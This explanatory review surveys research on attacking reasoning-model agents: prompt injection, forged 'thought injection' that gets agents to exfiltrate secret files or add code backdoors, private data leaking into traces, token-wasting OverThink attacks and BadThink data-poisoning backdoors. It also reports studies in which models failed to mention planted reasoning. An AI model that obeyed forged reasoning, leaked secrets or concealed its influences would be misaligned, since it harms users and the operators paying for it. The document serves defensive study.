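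Later evidence supports this concern. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, studied simulated banking tasks in which the same agent sometimes obeyed a planted instruction and sometimes resisted it. In nearly half of the runs where it resisted, the agent discussed the instruction in its reasoning. In one run where it obeyed a planted request to change a password, the first half of the trace never mentioned the request or passwords at all. Searching a trace for suspicious text can therefore miss real hijackings as well as raise false alarms.

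Wu and colleagues say a worse trace score matters more for some attacks than for others. In prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change the final output, so planted material that appears only in the trace matters less. But if a model writes out a password in its trace while explaining why it must not reveal it, anyone who can read the trace can see the password. Traces can also contain harmful instructions that the final answer leaves out.

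A reasoning trace matters more if the model can act while reasoning. Wu and colleagues tested this by telling open models how to write calls to outside services within their traces, then using 750 examples of planted text that tried to trigger a particular call. Phi-4-reasoning's robustness fell from 100% with 100 tokens of reasoning to about 87% with 8,000.

However, the tool calls were simulated because these models had no built-in way to use tools while reasoning. A limit of 100 tokens also leaves little room to write any call, safe or unsafe, which may partly explain the perfect starting score. Wu and colleagues say commercial models with real tools still need testing.

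### Stronger attackers

OpenAI also tested an attacker who, instead of only writing text, could directly adjust the numbers that represent part of the model's input, which outsiders normally can't do. More reasoning still helped the model resist in almost every task, but an attacker who could adjust enough of the input often succeeded at the levels of reasoning tested.

Altered images were another difficult case. An attacker can slightly change a picture's pixels so that a model misidentifies the object, though a person would still recognize it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of o1 that accepts images misclassified 46% of such pictures, and still misclassified 39% at the highest amount of reasoning shown. The paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, proposes that extra computation helps more when the attacked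 input resembles what the model saw in training. Longer reasoning doesn't let a model apply a rule to an input it has misread.

In the experiment closest to prompt injection, McDonald and colleagues used a photograph with an insulting sentence written on it. An attacker with full access to the model altered the photograph's pixels to make the model repeat the sentence. They tested three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, with different amounts of training on altered images. Telling the model to ignore text in the image clearly helped the version with the most such training, made little difference to the version with light training, and made the version with none easier to attack. They ran each condition only twice, so the harm to the last version is less certain than the benefit to the first.

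They also asked the models about an object's shape, colour or texture and measured how many rounds of pixel changes the attacker needed to force a wrong answer. In some tests they repeated a defensive instruction five times, which takes extra computation to read but isn't deliberation. With the largest changes allowed, the repetition raised the average from 25 rounds to 63 for the best-trained version, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the untrained one.

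Another test did use written reasoning. The table shows the share of 200 pictures each model classified correctly, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Model | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, no training on altered images | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| LLaVA, light training | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| LLaVA, extensive training | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
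| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |

On the altered pictures, only the two versions trained on such images improved by a statistically significant amount. But the three LLaVA versions correctly labeled 13, 19 and 22 more pictures, and the differences between those gains could easily be chance. The two largest models gained little, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. They had to choose from 1,000 labels instead of 30, so their scores can't be compared directly with LLaVA's.

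The best evidence comes from comparing two versions of the same model. McDonald and colleagues took InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a reasoning model that accepts images, and retrained only its image-processing component to withstand altered pixels. Thousands of tokens of reasoning made the model significantly more robust only after this retraining.

None of this tests instructions hidden in web pages or emails, where the model can read the words but has trouble knowing who wrote them. Still, the results support OpenAI's view that a model also needs to be able to separate instructions from data. If an agent can't tell a web page's text from its user's instructions, extra reasoning may help it as little as it helped the models that misread the pictures.

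### Early comparisons with chat models

These experiments vary how much one model reasons, so they don't show whether reasoning models are safer than chat models. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) was an early attempt to compare the two, using 35 sets of attack prompts on three reasoning models and three chat models. On average, attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the chat models.

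The results varied much more between types of attack. Prompt injection, here meaning input designed to override the system message, succeeded 58.2% of the time against reasoning models and 67.4% against chat models. For script injection, in which an attacker tries to make the model output web code that could steal a user's data, the rates were 4.4% and 33.1%. But adding a malicious suffix to a request worked 29.9% of the time against reasoning models and 7.7% against chat models. Reasoning models were also about twice as vulnerable to the "tree of attacks", an automated method of generating jailbreaks.

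The results differ widely from pair to pair, which the averages don't show. The table lists the success rate against each chat model, then against its reasoning counterpart.

| Attack | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | Llama 3.3 70B → Nemotron 49B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B → QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 52.0% → 52.6% | 82.0% → 68.0% | 68.1% → 54.1% |
| Script injection | 37.2% → 0.0% | 50.0% → 1.1% | 13.3% → 10.0% |
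| Suffix | 0.0% → 47.4% | 23.1% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 42.3% |
| Tree of attacks | 3.7% → 81.5% | 48.1% → 25.9% | 40.7% → 81.5% |

R1 did no better than V3 against prompt injection, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. R1 was also far more vulnerable than V3 to the suffix attack and the tree of attacks, while Nemotron was less vulnerable to both than its non-reasoning counterpart. Krishna and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may give too much weight to a strange suffix that a chat model would ignore. That doesn't explain why the suffix attack never succeeded against Nemotron.

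The model pairs are too poorly matched to show whether reasoning makes a model harder to hijack. NVIDIA's Nemotron has 49 billion parameters, while Meta's Llama has 70 billion. The Qwen chat model specializes in code, which may help explain why it agreed to write malware in 88.6% of cases, compared with 61.7% for QwQ. DeepSeek's pair is closer, but V3 had its own chat training. Any of these differences could affect security independently of reasoning.

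Even the reasoning models' small overall advantage depends on how the attacks are weighted. Of the 35 sets, 17 were variants of a single jailbreak that asks the model to play a character without rules, while the suffix attack and the tree-of-attacks method had one set each. If each of the seven types of attack counts equally, the reasoning models do slightly worse, at 45.1% against 44.4%. The tree-of-attacks figures also appear to come from only 27 responses per model, since they are all multiples of 1/27.

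### Agents with thinking on and off

Jia and colleagues made a much better-matched comparison using AgentDojo, which tests agents on simulated banking, Slack messages, office work and travel bookings. They replayed each task up to the point where the agent first read the planted text, then let the model continue from there several times, with thinking off and with thinking on. They counted an attack as successful if the agent then took an action that served the attacker, even if it got a detail wrong, such as the subject line of a bank transfer.

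| Model and tasks | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all four areas | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 94% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 6% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and Slack | 62% | 80% |
| SmolLM3-3B, banking and Slack | 13% | 12% |

Thinking helped both Qwen3 models, hurt Nemotron and Gemini, and made no real difference to SmolLM3. The tasks and the planted text were the same in both modes, so they can't explain these differences. However, all five models continued from steps that Qwen3-8B had taken without thinking. An agent that thinks from the start might reach the planted text in a different situation, or never read it.

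*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) also reports that turning on thinking raised the attack success rate against Qwen-Flash in seven of eight comparisons. For one type of attack on banking tasks, the rate doubled from 33% to 66%. The paper suggests that thinking makes the model better at carrying out complicated planted instructions without making it better at recognizing them.

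This could also explain Nemotron's jump from 6% to 51%. With thinking off, the model may have been unable to complete the attacker's task, as o1 was when it had too little reasoning to multiply the answer by 7. Checking this would require knowing how often Nemotron completed the user's tasks in each mode. If this explanation is right, more reasoning might bring the rate down again, but Jia and colleagues tested only one thinking setting per model, so their results can't show whether that happens.

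Jia and colleagues found that the length of the trace isn't the most important factor. On banking tasks, planted text that posed as a message from the user succeeded against Qwen3-8B 60% of the time without thinking and 38% with it. For text that openly told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, the rate fell only from 36% to 29%. The model reasoned for about as long in both cases, with medians of 1,145 and 1,202 tokens. They suggest that thinking makes more difference when two requests both seem to come from the user, because the model then has a real conflict to weigh, but they did not test this directly.

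Longer traces weren't a sign of safety within a single model either. From the same starting point, Qwen3-8B sometimes obeyed an injected instruction and sometimes resisted it. In a random pair of one obedient and one resistant run, the obedient run had the longer trace about 63% of the time. This doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the model to obey, since carrying out a second task may itself take more planning.

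The reasoning does affect the decision, though. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B gave mixed results in only 7% of situations, and in the rest it nearly always obeyed or nearly always resisted. With thinking on, 28% of situations gave mixed results. Jia and colleagues then cut traces from mixed banking situations at various points and let the model finish each one several times. The first 30% of a trace removed about a third of the uncertainty that remained after the model had read the planted text, and the first 70% removed about 60%. The model was therefore still deciding as it wrote, and reasoning can lead a model to obey planted text that it first treated as suspicious.

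This makes small differences between modes hard to measure. For the agents whose outcomes were mostly settled before they began reasoning, two runs of the same task agreed at least 90% of the time with thinking off, but 65% to 94% of the time with it on. On travel tasks, thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's rate by 4.6 points, but a comparison using one run per task would have shown an increase about one time in seven.

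Some differences in Anthropic's results are no larger than this. For agents that operate a computer, *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a page in hugobowne's guide to an Anthropic system card, lists attack success rates of 12.0% with extended thinking and 14.4% with standard thinking for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Mythos Preview, the rates are 0.43% and 0.39%. Opus 4.8 was clearly more vulnerable in the browser with thinking on, but extra safeguards removed most of the difference. After they were added, its rate was 0.5% with thinking and zero without, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*.

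Some safeguards use a separate language model to read incoming text and flag attacks. Thinking doesn't seem to help these detectors either. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compared Gemini, Claude and GPT models using a score that reflects both missed attacks and false alarms. Every model scored better with thinking off. But the Gemini and Claude models had only 1,024 tokens for thinking and the GPT models ran at low effort, so longer reasoning might still improve detection.

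## Can an attacker imitate a model's own reasoning?

Attackers can get many current models to follow injected instructions by imitating the models' own reasoning. When Ye and colleagues hid instructions in web pages, most agents almost never followed them. When the hidden text also imitated the agent's reasoning, every agent followed the instructions more than half the time. This attack has several names, including thought injection. It works much better on some models than on others, and the evidence conflicts on whether a model recognizes its own reasoning mainly by the text's role label or by the text's style.

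### Why forged reasoning carries authority

A reasoning model learns to act on the conclusions in its trace. If it calculates a total of 56 in the trace, it gives 56 in the answer without redoing the sum. The model should use a web page as information but never obey it. But the page and the trace reach the model in the same stream of tokens. If the model mistakes a passage in the page for its own reasoning, it may act on the passage's conclusion as if it had already considered the question.

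If this explanation is right, forged reasoning should work even without a good argument. Ye and colleagues tested this with 313 jailbreaks, each pairing a harmful request with forged reasoning that concluded the rules allowed an answer. Forgeries that gave plausible grounds succeeded 63% of the time. Those that relied on irrelevant details, such as the user's clothes, succeeded almost as often, at 60%.

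All six models in this test came from OpenAI. They complied with at most 4% of the requests without forged reasoning. Adding it raised compliance to more than 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and to between 17% and 52% for the three GPT-5 models, which have additional safety training.

The agent test is closer to a real prompt injection. The agent had access to a file of secrets and had to summarize a web page containing hidden instructions to send the file to an outside server. On 100 pages, this injection alone succeeded 0% to 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Adding a paragraph of forged reasoning raised the rates to 56–70%. In one run, the agent tried to upload the secrets after reading the forged reasoning, even though the user had warned it about malicious commands in the page and it had noted in its trace that it must not upload secrets.

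Ye and colleagues then had another model rewrite the forgeries from the chat test in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the style of a reasoning trace. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, so the argument alone accounts for little of the effect.

### What role probes measure

Ye and colleagues built role probes to see how a model internally represents the source of a text. A role probe is a simple classifier that estimates each token's role from the numbers the model computes for that token. To train the probes, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and copied each passage under five labels: system, user, reasoning, answer and tool. The copies contain the same words, so a probe can only learn the difference that the label makes. Real conversations would make poor training data, because a user's message has the user label and also sounds like a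 user, so a probe could learn to detect either the label or the style.

They then applied the probe to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct labels, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning. When they removed all the labels, the figure was 83%. When they labelled the whole conversation as user text, it was 85% again, and the probe gave the same passages a 2% probability of being user text.

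That is a single conversation, but a larger test gave similar results. In 200 conversations on four open models, users' messages scored 84% to almost 100% as user text when correctly labelled, and still scored 76% to 88% when Ye and colleagues labelled them as tool output. An agent faces the same situation when a web page contains a command that sounds like its user.

In the jailbreak tests on gpt-oss-20b, the forged reasoning scored higher as reasoning (79%) than the model's real trace (68%). The next table shows the results when Ye and colleagues removed only part of the style.

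| Change to the forged reasoning | Probe score as the model's reasoning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Different pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| One typical phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Five typical phrases replaced | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped sentences turned into standard prose | 42% | 26% |
| Full rewrite | 20% | 10% |

The attack success rate falls as the probe score falls, which is what role confusion predicts. (The exact figures are uncertain. The table is for gpt-oss-20b alone, but its first and last success rates match the averages for all six models, and the paper elsewhere puts this model above 80%.)

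Ye and colleagues also sorted 626 attempts by probe score and found that success rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of the attempts were full rewrites, which were already known to score low and fail often. Sorting by score would largely separate the rewrites from the originals even if the score predicted nothing else.

The probes learned only the effect of labels and still responded to unlabelled text, so the model must represent style and labels in overlapping ways. Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model. The probes can't show that much, because each probe reads only one pattern for each role, and the model might record the true label in another. If commands in a web page register mostly as user text, it is also puzzling that most agents ignored the ordinary injections.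 Ye and colleagues think those agents recognized the attack from training. That is plausible, but the agents may also have kept some record of where the text came from.

### Labels or style?

*I Think, Therefore I Attack*, by Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026), reports a much larger effect from labels that mark text as reasoning. The researchers asked agents to summarize a business document that contained planted text. The text was meant to make the agent either open a connection through which an attacker could read secret files or add a backdoor to a project's code. It was written in the target model's own reasoning style, in another model's style or in the wording of an ordinary injection. Each style was tested with and without the labels.

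The table gives the success rate with labels, then without.

| Target model | Style of planted text | Secret files | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Its own | 42% → 8% | 50% → 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | GLM-5.2's | 20% → 6% | 14% → 2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Ordinary wording | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Its own | 16% → 2% | 0% → 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | MiniMax-M2.5's | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Ordinary wording | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

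On MiniMax-M2.5, adding labels made text written in the model's own style about five times as effective. Labels around ordinary wording never worked, so the high success rates required both the labels and the style. GLM-5.2 was far more resistant. Each figure comes from only 50 runs, so 8% is four successes, and a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The result for ordinary wording is more certain because it never succeeded in 400 runs across the eight conditions.

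The forgeries that Ye and colleagues used had no reasoning labels and still succeeded in 56% to 70% of the agent runs. The results may differ partly because the two groups tested labels differently. Ye and colleagues put reasoning-style text under a label that contradicted it, such as "user", and found that the label did not expose the forgery. Illendula and colleagues added a false label that matched the style, and found that it made the forgery more convincing. These findings are compatible, since Ye and colleagues also found that a plain statement about who wrote a text changes its probe score, and a forged label is such a statement.

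The models and tasks also differed. In the chat test, forged reasoning without labels succeeded 74% of the time on MiniMax-M2 and 92% on GLM-4.6, which are earlier models from the same two companies. Their successors may have been trained against this attack, which was public by then. Illendula and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the whole task, whereas Ye and colleagues counted any attempt to send the file. The forgeries by Ye and colleagues were also exaggerated enough to score higher than real reasoning, so they may have needed labels less than Illendula and colleagues' imitations of genuine traces did, though neither study tested this.

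The effect of style in the MiniMax results is also uncertain because the text in the target's own style came from a trace that the target had written about the same malicious task. The text therefore contained the target's plan as well as its style, and a model might follow it because the plan suits it. Illendula and colleagues acknowledge this and say the next step is to swap plans and styles between models.

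Other experiments also found that labels have some effect. *ChatInject* (2025) imitated the labels that separate roles in a model's conversations. Planted text written as a multi-turn conversation succeeded 13.8% of the time on average without the imitated labels and 45.6% with them. The gain was small on Grok-2, whose conversation format has only weak labels.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote a reason for omitting an obvious item directly into a model's real trace, and the model treated the decision as its own. When they put the same text in the user's message, the model attributed it to the user. So a model can sometimes keep track of where reasoning came from. But this was a small case study, and the researchers did not try to match each model's style closely.

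### Where the leaked data appeared

In a separate experiment, Illendula and colleagues gave three other models a fictional database of 150 bank customers and told them to keep the records private. An attacker who controlled only the user's message then tried 100 forged thoughts, ten times each, with and without reasoning labels. An attack succeeded if any complete record field, such as an account number, appeared anywhere in the output.

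| Model | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 11.8% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.8% | 13.4% |

Labels clearly helped the attacker on GLM-5.3-Flash and made no reliable difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The result for Qwen3.8-27B falls in between. It is less certain than 1,000 runs per condition would suggest, because each prompt was repeated ten times.

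Of the 629 runs that leaked data, 68% leaked it only in the answer, 21% only in the trace and 11% in both. A filter that reads only the answer would miss about a fifth of these leaks. In some runs, the model identified a probable attack and still wrote private data in its trace.

Illendula and colleagues warn that removing labels can move leaks into the trace, because the share of leaks found only there rises. Counts calculated from their percentages support this for one model but not for another. On Qwen3.8-27B, runs that leaked only in the trace rose from about 18 to 33 when the labels were removed, while leaks in the answer fell from about 117 to 65. On GLM-5.3-Flash, trace-only leaks fell from about 19 to 11, and their share rose only because leaks in the answer fell by a larger proportion.

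### Recovering from a planted thought

A model might still notice that something is wrong after a false thought enters its trace. Researchers have tested this by writing text directly into open models' traces. An outside attacker usually can't do that, so these experiments show how models respond once a deception has worked, not how often it works.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, started models' traces with reasoning about a different question. When asked directly, the larger models were nearly perfect at identifying such reasoning as irrelevant, but they were much worse at abandoning it. The researchers read 30 failures by a 70-billion-parameter model. In 28 of them, the model continued with the wrong topic, and in nearly all 30 it also checked its reasoning about the wrong question.

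Larger models did worse than smaller ones when the irrelevant thought was short. Given the first tenth of an irrelevant trace, the smallest of the distilled R1 models scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Two other model families showed a similar pattern. The smallest models also gave the fewest harmful answers when the planted thought contained a harmful request. But the larger R1 models were more resistant when the same kind of attack came through the user's message. A model that does well on ordinary jailbreak tests may therefore do badly when the attack is in its reasoning trace.

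A later study, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), found nearly the opposite. The researchers inserted wrong steps, invented facts and unrelated text into models' traces. The models usually still reached the right answer, and larger ones recovered more often. With changes about 30% of the way through the trace, QwQ-32B recovered on 99% of problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 65%.

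Differences in set-up probably explain much of the disagreement. Von Recum and colleagues let each model begin a problem itself and then changed its trace, usually only the latest step, so the model still had its own correct reasoning to return to. Yang and colleagues planted the thought before the model had written anything. Von Recum and colleagues also used only problems that every model could solve. Even in their tests, changes near the beginning did more damage. When they inserted unrelated reasoning a tenth of the way into a model's trace on logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after it improved recovery by 20 percentage points on average, so without that cue the models must have failed to recover on at least a fifth of those problems.

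The word helps because models tend to recover by expressing doubt. Doubt rose sharply after most insertions and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing a model's correct reasoning in a more confident style roughly halved the rate of doubtful sentences and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although the content was the same. Style therefore affects how a model continues its reasoning as well as whether it treats the reasoning as its own.

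Models may also fail to report a planted thought. Hao and colleagues asked three models why they had left out the obvious item. When the planted reason was a hatred of humans, the models mentioned it in only 1% to 18% of cases and otherwise gave an unrelated explanation. When it was more reasonable, they mentioned it in 14% to 71%. Hao and colleagues interpret this as concealment. A simpler possibility, suggested by a summary of the role-confusion research by Ye and colleagues, is that training doesn't reward models for reporting what is in their traces, so some may never learn to do it.

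### A new role for an old failure

Attackers imitated trusted roles before models had reasoning traces. They wrote text that looked like a system message, or planted commands that sounded like the user. Ye and colleagues argue that thought injection exploits the same weakness and changes only the role the attacker imitates.

Their best evidence comes from ordinary injections without any forged reasoning. They hid the same command in web pages 1,000 times, varying the text around it, and gave each case a "user score" for how strongly gpt-oss-20b represented the command as coming from the user. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 70% in the group with the highest. Because the command's wording was constant, a more persuasive request can't explain the difference. Some of the surrounding text claimed that the command came from the user, but the score still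 predicted success after the researchers controlled for the claimed source. They estimated that each additional 10 points on the score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

Role confusion also helps explain the older problem that models often let a user's instruction override the system message. In gpt-oss-20b, the probes gave early text a high system score whatever its label, but gave a correctly labelled system message only about 5% when it came later. The probe scores also partly predicted which of two conflicting instructions the model would follow, and were a better predictor than text length.

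The weakness is old, but the model's reasoning is an especially useful role for attackers to imitate because forged reasoning can supply the decision to carry out a command. With only a forged user command, the agent may still consider whether to follow it. In the agent test, the planted command scored 51% as user text and the forged reasoning scored 84% as the model's own, so the agent appeared to have both a request and its own approval. Training had made most of these agents resistant to ordinary injections, but it did not protect them from the same command with forged reasoning attached.

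An attack of this kind may not require a reasoning model. The chat test also worked 84% of the time on Kimi-K2-Instruct, which Moonshot released as a chat model without a separate thinking stage, so it can't mistake the text for its own trace in quite the same way. It may have learned from its training data that text in this style usually comes before an answer, or it may have treated the false policy as real. A rewritten version of the attack would help to separate these explanations, but Ye and colleagues did not publish one for this model.

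### Defences and their limits

The easiest defence is to remove reasoning labels from everything the model reads. On MiniMax-M2.5, this would have stopped about four fifths of the successful attacks written in the model's own style. It did not help Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and it can't stop forgeries that have no labels. Illendula and colleagues also report that labels make agents less likely to warn the user about planted text, so removing them might also lead to more warnings. Their figures show a clear benefit only for text in MiniMax's style. GLM-5.2 failed to mention the planted secrets task in 92% of runs when that text had labels and in 22% when it did not. When the text was in GLM's own style, GLM-5.2 almost never mentioned the attack, with or without labels.

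A stronger version of this idea would carry the source of each token in a channel that outsiders can't write to. Some researchers have tried to build the source into the model's internal representation of every token, instead of relying on labels at the start and end of a passage. Ye and colleagues did not test these designs, but suggest using role probes to check whether the designs separate the roles inside a model. Changing the label format is not enough by itself. The GLM-5 models no longer use the older style of reasoning label, yet GLM-5.3-Flash was the model most affected by that label in the database test. Illendula and colleagues suspect the model may have retained the weakness from earlier training.

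Filters could look for reasoning-style text in documents and tool results before the model reads them. Text that sounds less like reasoning is harder to detect but also less effective as an attack. However, attacks with one typical phrase replaced still succeeded 42% of the time, so a filter would have to catch partial imitations too. It would also have to let through harmless documents that contain reasoning, such as worked solutions or saved conversations with a model. Role probes might do better than a filter that uses only the words, because they measure how the target model represents the text. Ye and colleagues raise this possibility but did not measure how many attacks such a detector would miss.

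Developers can also train models on examples of forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues expect this to work against forgeries like theirs, but distinguish it from teaching a model to recognize where text came from. A model that has only learned to discount reasoning-style text will also discount its own reasoning, and may then reason less effectively. Unless models actually learn to recognize the source of text, they expect developers to keep blocking individual attacks as new ones appear, a conclusion quoted in Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026). Training this recognition is hard, though, because a model can learn to rely on a shortcut, such as the text's position, instead of its source.

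Limiting an agent's actions can prevent harm even when the model can't tell forged reasoning from its own. An agent that only summarizes documents doesn't need to open outside connections, and blocking them would have stopped the theft of the secret files even if the model had accepted the forged reasoning completely. The backdoor is harder to prevent this way because a coding agent needs permission to change code.

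## What else can go wrong through the reasoning trace?

An attacker can make a reasoning model waste thousands of tokens without changing its answer, or get it to reason too little to resist another attack. The trace can also contain private data that the answer leaves out. A model that answers without reasoning first has no separate trace to exploit, so these weaknesses mostly come with reasoning. Several defences exist, but researchers have tested only a few, and those usually failed or made the model less useful.

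### Planted problems that waste tokens

Companies that build on commercial models pay for reasoning tokens as well as for answers. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) shows how an outsider can increase that cost through indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides a problem in a web page or file, together with a reason for solving it. When a model reads the page or file to answer a user's question, it works through the hidden problem in its trace and then answers the user as usual. The same text could also work on a chat model, but the model would have to do the extra work in its visible answer.

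The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens and the accuracy, without the attack and then with it, for some of the nine models they tested.

| Model | Factual questions, tokens | Factual questions, accuracy | Murder mysteries, tokens | Murder mysteries, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 | 91% → 95% | 1,300 → 7,710 | 74% → 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 | 89% → 87% | 380 → 710 | 58% → 52% |
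| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 | 84% → 80% | 1,030 → 5,770 | 80% → 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 | 76% → 72% | 1,180 → 5,680 | 58% → 66% |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 | 78% → 83% | 670 → 1,810 | 80% → 66% |
| Mistral | 1,050 → 3,600 | 60% → 60% | 800 → 3,980 | 68% → 60% |

The largest increase was 46-fold, for o1 on a second set of factual questions. The ratio is so high mainly because these questions were easy, and o1 used only 160 tokens on them without the attack. The attack added about 7,300. It added nearly as many, about 6,600, on the factual questions in the table, but that was only a 13-fold increase because o1 used 570 tokens on those without the attack.

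Kumar and colleagues say that the attack preserves accuracy, which is nearly true. Accuracy fell by about 2 points on average across all nine models and five tests. The murder mysteries are an exception, with accuracy falling for eight of the nine models and by almost 6 points on average across all nine. Each model answered only about 50 of these questions, so a single model's drop could be chance, but drops in eight of the nine are harder to attribute to chance.

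Problems that people find easier sometimes produce longer traces. On average, o1, o1-mini and R1 spent about 8,900 tokens on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and 21,100 on Sudoku puzzles. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model keeps going when it can check each small step and go back if the step fails. On a very hard problem, it may have no way to check its work and so may stop sooner.

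### Why a correct answer hides the attack

Most defences against prompt injection check for harmful requests, forbidden output or suspicious actions, and this attack involves none of them. Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial or open-source detectors, and none flagged the planted text. Users get a correct answer, so they have no reason to complain except perhaps about the wait. Many also pay a flat fee or nothing, so the company that runs the application pays for the extra reasoning. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, the attack would raise the cost of reasoning for 1,000 of the factual questions in the table from $6 to about $36.

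The company can see how many tokens it pays for, but reasoning length varies a lot from question to question. Suppose 1% of requests reach a planted page and use 13 times as many reasoning tokens as usual. The total would rise by only 12%, which the company could mistake for the effect of a week of harder questions.

The attack also worked on coding agents, which still passed all their tests. Planted text in skill files, which give an agent instructions for a type of task, increased reasoning tokens 4.3-fold in Codex, 2.8-fold in Claude Code and 12.7-fold in OpenCode. Claude Code had the smallest increase in reasoning tokens, but its visible output also more than quadrupled, from about 2,500 tokens to 10,500. A programmer might notice the extra files that the agents sometimes wrote to solve the planted problem.

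Newer models did not resist the attack better. On the factual questions, o3-mini and GPT-5 both used about 560 reasoning tokens without the attack, but with it o3-mini used 2,180 and GPT-5 used 3,610. Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Kumar and colleagues compare only the Claude models' totals under attack, so some of this difference may come from the newer model reasoning longer in general.

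An attacker may not need to plant a separate problem. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) automatically alters questions to make them incomplete or contradictory, which also produces very long traces. It cites earlier work in which reasoning models given problems with missing information repeated the same reasoning instead of abstaining. The failure to stop that leads to invented answers can therefore also waste compute. Kumar and colleagues object that questions altered in this way are visibly mangled, so a consistency check should catch them.

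### Filters, paraphrases and limits

Kumar and colleagues tested two ways of cleaning a page before the model reads it. In one, GPT-4o kept only the parts relevant to the user's question, and in the other, a model paraphrased the page. They tried both against a general attack, which works on any page, and a tailored one, which ties the planted problem to the page's subject. Without an attack, the model answered 60% of the questions correctly.

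| Defence and attack | Reasoning length, compared with no attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, general attack | 6 times | 0% |
| Filter, tailored attack | 0.8 times | 30% |
| Paraphrase, general attack | 0.5 times | 50% |
| Paraphrase, tailored attack | 1.5 times | 40% |

The filter stopped the tailored attack from wasting tokens but halved the accuracy, probably because it removed useful facts along with the planted problem. Against the general attack, it did more harm than good. Paraphrasing worked better, although it also lowered accuracy.

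These results are only a rough guide. All the accuracy figures are multiples of 10%, which suggests the test used very few questions, and the paper's text gives 40% where its table has 30%. The table also shows accuracy rising from 60% to 100% when there is an attack and no defence, which is hard to believe. The filter and the paraphraser weren't tested on clean pages, so it isn't clear how much of the loss comes from the defences themselves.

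A limit on reasoning tokens would cap the bill. But if a model reaches the limit while it is still working on the planted problem, the user may get an incomplete answer or none, so an attack that would only have slowed the service makes it fail. A low limit would also block legitimate work, such as solving a Sudoku puzzle for a user who asked for it. Kumar and colleagues suggest choosing the reasoning effort from the user's question alone, so that text on a web page can't increase it. They also suggest monitoring the trace for work unrelated to the question, but they tested neither idea.

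### Overthinking built in by training

In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) train the same behaviour into the model itself. They assume the attacker can alter part of someone else's fine-tuning data, for example by contributing to a public dataset. In the altered examples, the question contains an unusual turn of phrase, and the reasoning begins with a long stretch of fluent padding before the normal solution. The fine-tuned model learns a backdoor, which means that it produces padding when a question contains that turn of phrase and behaves normally otherwise.

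Liu and colleagues tested six open reasoning models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning them on 500 examples, 30% of which were altered. In nearly every test, the trigger phrase made all the traces at least twice as long as normal. The average increase was 7- to 18-fold on a set of competition math problems and 30- to 64-fold on simpler word problems. They think the word problems invite more open-ended reasoning, but the ratio may also be higher because the normal traces are shorter. Altering 10% of the examples, or about 50, was enough to make the backdoor work every time in the two models they checked.

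By one estimate, a triggered response from a 32-billion-parameter model takes three to five minutes instead of five to ten seconds and uses about 26 times as much energy. Users would notice the delay even if they never saw the trace, so a real attacker would probably choose shorter padding. Shorter padding also worked, and one version made traces just under four times as long.

The claim that answers stay the same holds only for the larger models. In the main tests, which used 15 problems each, accuracy in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models changed by at most 8 points, or about one answer. In the smaller models, it changed by as much as 86 points. By the paper's formula, those changes would be improvements, but the formula doesn't match the paper's discussion of them. Large losses are far more plausible, and they would soon draw attention to the backdoor.

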